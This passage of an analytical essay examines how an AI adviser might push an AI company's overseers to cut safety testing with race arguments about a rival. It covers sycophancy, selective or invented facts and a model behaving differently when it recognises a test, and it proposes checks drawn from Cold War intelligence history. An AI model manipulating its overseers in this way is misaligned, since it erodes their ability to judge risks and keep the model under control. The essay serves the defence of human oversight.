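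Sharing an adviser is sometimes safer. If five developers use independent advisers, there is a 67% chance that at least one cuts its safety checks, compared with 20% if they share one. Sharing is therefore safer if one developer's cuts would lead all the others to follow. If the others would keep their checks, separate advisers are better because most developers will usually stay careful. The careful developers then show that waiting is possible, and regulators can compare them with the ones that hurried.

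A shared adviser can also make weak evidence look strong. A company that sees four rivals cutting their tests may conclude that four groups of experts have independently judged the cuts safe or necessary. If all four relied on the same model that advises the company, their decisions add little evidence beyond the advice it already had.

Leading developers would probably consult their own models, not a competitor's, which reduces this risk. But separate models can share habits. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and found that sycophancy was widespread. A sycophantic model would agree with an overseer who favoured haste, but also with one who favoured waiting. It would therefore push all developers the same way only if their overseers already leaned that way, as they might if each company believed its rivals would never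 slow down.

### Why it might not work

Sustained deception may be too hard for an AI system if it relies on invented facts. A company might take weeks to decide on a release, and during that time many employees would question the adviser in separate conversations. A false story about the rival would have to stay consistent across all of them and with the company's records, and one contradiction could expose it. This is less of an obstacle for an adviser that selects true facts, and almost no obstacle for one that has a steady bias and isn't hiding anything.

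Major decisions also involve many people. Suppose five overseers must all agree to cut the tests, and the adviser has an independent 60% chance of persuading each of them. It will persuade all five only about 8% of the time. But this protection depends on the overseers making independent judgments. If they all read the same briefing, written by the same AI system, the chance of persuading all five could be much closer to 60%. In some companies, the leadership can overrule a safety group, so the adviser might need to convince only a few people.

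An adviser that brings up the rival in every conversation could make overseers wonder why and test the model more thoroughly. Some evidence suggests that people are less wary than this. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, research has not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. But these studies did not involve people whose job was to look for faults in the system advising them.

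Overseers also listen to colleagues they have known for years. In the 2026 experiments the persuaders and participants were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. A respected head of safety might be more persuasive than an AI system, however much text the system produces. But overseers who use the same AI adviser every day may come to trust it as they would a colleague.

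Researchers who study such risks disagree about how plausible they are. For *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers about a scenario in which AI advice leads a chief executive to cut testing because of a false threat from a rival. Four rated it realistic or very realistic. Eight people are too few to show what the field believes, and their ratings are opinions about what could happen.

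None of these experiments put a race or replaceability argument to people who decide whether to release an AI system. The persuasion studies used British political issues and a £1 donation, and the sycophancy studies used personal conflicts. The closest test of the argument's wording was Danzer and Holzmann's sentence about someone else taking a seat on a plane. It had little effect, but it was fixed text, and in the 2025 study talking to an AI system was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the system had written. Overseers know far more about AI than the participants did and have much more to lose from a mistake, but they would also be hearing the argument from a system they rely on for much of their other work.

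## How can an overseer check such an argument?

A race argument depends on facts about a rival that overseers mostly cannot see. Governments have long had the same problem with military rivals, and historians can now compare what officials believed with what the other side was doing. They have found both large overestimates and large underestimates.

### How well governments have judged their rivals

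During the Second World War, American scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Scientists in Germany had split uranium in 1938, and many people thought the country might be up to two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran an American laboratory, warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before America's were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that its scientists knew as much as his own, which was reasonable because the two countries had then made about equal progress. But he was also asking for a faster American programme, so the warning served his goal.

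The Germans continued some research, but by late 1942 they no longer expected to be able to build a bomb, according to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Americans kept racing them for about two more years. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was not leading to a bomb. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final while some reports remained unexplained. In November 1944 the head of an Allied mission that had examined German laboratories and documents concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one.

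The discovery changed little. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project to deter Hitler, left at the end of 1944. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that many colleagues had also joined mainly because of the race with Germany, but stayed. Most often, they stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers.

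After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans came to believe that it had a large lead in intercontinental missiles, which they called the "missile gap". The table compares what intelligence analysts estimated with what they or historians found later. The top row's figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The rest come from two documents that the State Department published, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) and a 1963 estimate.

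| Estimate made | For | CIA or joint estimate | Air Force estimate | Later finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 missiles | 500 missiles | 2 missiles |
| September 1961 | 1961 | 10–25 launchers | About 50 launchers | 4 launchers |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 launchers | About 250 launchers | 105–120 launchers (October 1963) |

The early missile estimates measured what the Soviet Union could build, not what it was likely to build. The State Department's 1958 *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* estimated that it could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The analysts explained in a footnote that they had chosen these numbers arbitrarily, to give some measure of Soviet production capacity. People then compared them with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. During the supposed missile gap, the United States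 always had at least as many intercontinental missiles in place as the Soviet Union.

Some people also had reasons to prefer high estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force benefited from a large Soviet threat, and its estimates were consistently the highest. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

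Analysts forecast much more accurately once they could see the missile sites. By September 1961 they had positively identified Soviet deployment complexes for the first time, and their forecast for 1963 was about right. But according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, analysts in the 1960s underestimated the number of Soviet launchers by about as much as they had overestimated it in the 1950s. They had not recognised how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to catch up. Their forecasts for the next year or so were more accurate than those for several years ahead.

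Western governments also underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 (Leitenberg, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to do the opposite (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). It signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons just as it was starting a massive expansion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The programme involved 65,000 people (Leitenberg and Zilinskas 2012, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). When the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989, he revealed that it was ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected.

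Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported Leitenberg and Zilinskas's conclusion that Soviet officials, too, misjudged their rival, and seem to have made more of their own anthrax weapon because they mistakenly believed there was an American anthrax build-up.

When Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, its defenders could have correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would not do the same. To justify keeping the programme, they would also have needed to explain how American anthrax would protect anyone from Soviet anthrax better than the nuclear weapons the United States already had.

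Discounting alarming reports about a rival would have helped in 1957 but done harm in the 1970s, so an overseer cannot simply discount them all. Overseers can learn more by asking whether anyone has observed the rival directly, how far ahead the forecast extends and what the forecaster gains from it.

### What outsiders can know about an AI rival

Anyone can test a model once its developer has released it. The research institute Epoch AI and the British government's AI Security Institute publish measurements of leading models. Open-weight models seem to trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. However, people disagree about the size of the American lead over China.

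Estimates based on public models are less informative about models that companies have not released. Suppose a rival's best public model is three months behind the company's. If each firm keeps its newest models to itself for up to three months, the rival's newest model could be anywhere from level with the company's to six months behind.

Capability is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Barnett and Scher list how to measure the American lead as an open research question. They think AI projects are probably quite visible at present, though, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. An outsider may therefore be able to tell that a rival is training a large model without knowing how capable it is or when the rival will release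 it.

Even a finished model may never be released, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. A competitor that had cut its own tests to release first would have given up safety to beat a release that never happened.

Outsiders know least about how careful a rival is. Companies publish some of their test results, but they use different tests and choose what to disclose. A careless-rival argument needs a fairly precise figure for the rival's risk, because small changes in it can greatly change the break-even chance of the rival coming first. In the earlier worked example, lowering the rival's risk from 10% to 7% raised that chance from 60% to 84%.

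### Writing the comparison down

Overseers can start by writing down what they would need to believe for cutting the tests to be right. In the same worked example, the first system released settles the outcome. The rival's risk is 10%, and the company's is 2% if it runs all its tests or 6% if it skips the last four weeks of them. The overseers don't know whether the rival is close to release.

Suppose a nearby rival has a 90% chance of releasing first if the company finishes the tests and a 20% chance if the company cuts them. For a distant rival, those chances are 10% and zero. Cutting the tests then lowers the expected risk by 2.4 percentage points if the rival is near and raises it by 3.2 points if the rival is far away. The overseers should cut the tests only if they are more than 57% confident that the rival is near.

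Writing down this threshold settles who has to prove what. Groves wanted every contrary report explained before he would dismiss the possibility of a German bomb, and nobody could have met that standard until Germany's defeat. An overseer who demanded proof that the rival was near would make the opposite mistake and reject many correct race arguments. With these figures, the overseer needs to know only whether "near" is somewhat more likely than "far".

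Overseers also need to ask how likely an outcome is, not just whether it is possible. An adviser who warns that the rival could release in nineteen days may be telling the truth even if the chance is 5%. In January 1960, American defence officials began giving Congress estimates of what the Soviet Union would probably build, rather than what it could build. The CIA's forecast in early 1960 was 36 missiles by the end of the year, which was far closer than its original 100 but still eighteen times the actual number. Analysts needed to see the missile sites before they could do much better.

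The overseers can investigate for a week while the tests continue. Suppose a week of testing lowers the company's own risk from 6% to 5%, and a week's delay raises a nearby rival's chance of coming first from 20% to 35%. The table shows the expected risk from several choices, including a limited release to vetted customers, for which the company's own risk is 3%. The last column assumes the rival is equally likely to be near or far.

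| Choice (invented figures) | Rival is near | Rival is far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish all the tests | 9.2% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Cut the tests now | 6.8% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Investigate for a week and learn the truth | 6.8% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Investigate for a week and be right three times in four | 7.4% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Limited release that protects most of the lead | 5.1% | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| Limited release that protects none of it | 9.3% | 3.7% | 6.5% |

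Investigating for a week is better than either finishing the tests or cutting them immediately, even if the investigation gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If the rival is near, the week's delay does almost no harm in this example, because the tests done in that time make up for it. Even if the company learned nothing from those tests, a fully reliable investigation would still bring the average down to 5.1%. But the result depends on how much a week matters. If overseers had good reason to think the rival would release tomorrow, they would not have seven days to investigate.

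Overseers need to examine the alternatives as closely as the original proposal. The limited release, for example, is the best choice in the table if it protects most of the lead and the worst if it protects none. To judge how much it protects, the overseers would need to ask what the company gains by being first. A few hundred customers might be enough to keep investors interested but not to set an industry standard.

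The company could also run the tests relevant to the worrying behaviour found earlier first, so that a later decision to cut would drop the least useful ones. It could release the model without the permissions that make the behaviour dangerous, for example by not letting it run code or use the internet. It could also ask the rival to delay. An adviser who has compared cutting the tests only with finishing them has not yet shown that cutting is the best choice.

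### Getting another estimate

Overseers should get their estimate of the rival from somebody other than the AI system arguing for relaxing the checks. Between 1957 and 1961, British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and estimated the Soviet intercontinental missile force more accurately. For most of that period they did poorly on medium-range missiles, so an outside estimate is not always better. But if two estimates differ widely, overseers can conclude that the evidence does not settle the matter.

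Overseers can also check the adviser's record. Suppose that in the past year it forecast ten times that some competitor would release a major model within a month, and only three of those forecasts were right. If it now says that the rival will release within a month, the overseers might start from a probability of about 30%, however confident the adviser sounds. That is well below the 57% they need. Ten forecasts are a small sample, and the overseers should leave out any that led the company to act, because the company's own release may have changed what the rival did.

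An overseer can also ask for the strongest case on the other side, which helps even if both sides select their facts. In the earlier example, after 25 days, an adviser who reported alarming news whenever it could had left an overseer 94% confident that a rival was near, when the rival was actually distant.

Suppose a second adviser reads the same two pieces of news each day and reports a reassuring one whenever there is one, which is on about 21 of the 25 days. By comparing the two briefings, the overseer can work out that neither piece was alarming on about 9 days and neither was reassuring on about 4. Given those counts, the overseer should be about 98% confident that the rival is far away.

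Neither adviser has to be impartial, but both must tell the truth and search the same news. Another copy of the first model would be a poor choice for the opposite side, because it may share the first copy's bias and argue less forcefully. A model from a different developer would be better, or an engineer who wants the tests to continue.

### Asking what would have favoured caution

An adviser that recommends less testing because a rival is close should usually recommend more when the rival is far behind. Before the next report on the rival arrives, overseers can ask the adviser what rival release date would lead it to recommend two extra weeks of tests. If it cannot name one, it may have decided on haste for other reasons. An adviser could argue that the company must hurry because the rival is close, and later that it must hurry to make the most of its lead. Each argument might be sound,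 but if the adviser argues for haste no matter where the rival stands, its advice does not depend on news about the rival.

Overseers can test whether an AI adviser's recommendation depends on the rival's progress. They can give 20 fresh copies the real file and give another 20 a version in which the rival is a year behind. If 18 copies recommend cutting the tests in the first case and 3 in the second, the rival's progress matters to the advice. If the numbers are 18 and 17, it hardly matters, and the overseers should ask what does. They could also keep the rival's progress the same and change who benefits, for example by telling some copies that the tests affect the adviser's own permissions.

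This experiment would show overseers how the adviser uses its premises, but not whether those premises are true. A model can respond sensibly to the rival's date in the experiment and still present a false date in the real case. It may also answer differently from usual if it recognises the experiment as a test.

### Rules that overseers can set in advance

Overseers are better placed to choose these procedures when no rival is close. Under pressure, each of them is easy to dismiss as a delay. A company could settle five things before the next race argument arrives:

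1. **Who decides.** Someone whose pay does not depend on the release date has to agree to any cut.
2. **What evidence counts.** Two sources that did not rely on each other must support the claim about the rival, with a stated probability.
3. **How long to wait.** The tests continue for a fixed period, such as seven days, while staff check the claim.
4. **How much risk is too much.** The company will not release a model above a set level of risk, whatever its rivals do.
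5. **When the exception ends.** The company writes down the fact that justified the cut and restores the tests if that fact turns out to be false.

The last rule deals with what happened at Los Alamos. If the American project had recorded in 1942 that it was hurrying because of Germany, its leaders would have had to give a new reason in 1944. They might have cited the continuing war with Japan, but they would have had to defend that reason openly. An AI company that has cut its tests to beat a rival's release expected in nineteen days can check on the twentieth day whether the release has happened. If it hasn't, the company can resume testing and limit access to its own model until the tests are finished. That would not work for an open-weight model, which the company cannot take back.

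A waiting period is useful mainly for what people find out during it. The persuasive effect of talking to an AI system fades, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study more than a third of it remained after a month. Waiting seven days without checking anything would therefore leave most overseers about as persuaded as before.

The risk ceiling is the most controversial rule. Suppose the rival's system has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and finishing the tests would raise the rival's chance of coming first from 20% to 70%. On the earlier formula, the company should cut its tests even if doing so raised its own system's risk from 2% to 30%, because the expected risk would be 34.0%, compared with 35.6% if it finished them. A ceiling of 5% would forbid this, and if the figures are right, the expected risk would be 1.6 percentage points higher as a result.

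But the company could easily be wrong about the rival. If the rival's true risk is 45% instead of 50%, finishing the tests is safer. No one can currently estimate a competitor's chance of disaster that precisely, and the people making the estimate may want to release. Without a ceiling on risk, a company can justify almost any danger by assuming its rival is dangerous enough. A ceiling also lets rivals rely on the company's caution, which matters if their own caution depends on it.

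Bartling and Özdemir's experiments offer some support for settling such rules early, since they suggest that a clear norm against an act may limit the excuse that somebody else would do it. However, Anthropic gave up its own strict promise under competitive pressure. Companies can usually rewrite their own rules, so a ceiling is harder to change if it is set by law or if changing it requires an outside body's consent.

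### Letting outsiders look

The 1972 treaty on biological weapons did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union could sign it and expand its programme, and American officials had no reliable way to find out. The lack of inspections may also have hurt the United States by leaving it no routine way to prove to Soviet officials that its own programme was over. Some of them seem to have gone on believing that it was still running.

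An AI company's overseers need to know whether a rival is still testing, and the rival's overseers may be hearing a race argument about the company. Outside evaluators with the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could answer a few narrow questions, such as whether a safety test is still running or whether a release is likely within a month, without revealing how either company builds its models.

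Such reports could be useful even if they were sometimes wrong. In the coordination game, a company should keep its checks if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will do the same. Suppose it starts out 60% confident, and an evaluator who is right 80% of the time reports that the rival's tests are still running. The company's confidence should rise to about 86%, and it should keep its own tests. If the evaluator instead reports that the rival has stopped testing, the company's confidence should fall to about 27%, which would make the race argument much stronger.

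Companies may be reluctant to let evaluators pass such information to a competitor, and competition law could restrict it. Evaluators would also be better at judging a competitor's current position than predicting its future one. In the 1960s, American analysts could count Soviet launchers but misjudged how many more the Soviet Union would build. This uncertainty matters less for a decision about four weeks of tests than for the claim that a country that loses its lead this year will stay behind permanently.

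### If the argument is right

Any procedure that slows down bad race arguments will also slow down good ones. In the example with four weeks of tests left, finishing them when the rival was near would raise the expected risk from 6.8% to 9.2%. Overseers who never accept a race argument will sometimes cause serious increases in risk like this one. Compton's request for more speed would have looked wise if Germany had made the same decision as the United States in 1942. He was right to ask for more intelligence about the German programme as well.

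Suppose the company's overseers spend their week checking. Two independent sources agree that the rival will probably release within a fortnight, and an outside evaluator reports that the rival has skipped most of its safety tests. The week's tests have found nothing worse than the behaviour the company already knew about, and the company's own risk is below the ceiling. The overseers would now have good reason to shorten the remaining three weeks. They could begin with a limited release, keep the most important tests running, and set a date to restore the rest if the rival has not released its model by then.
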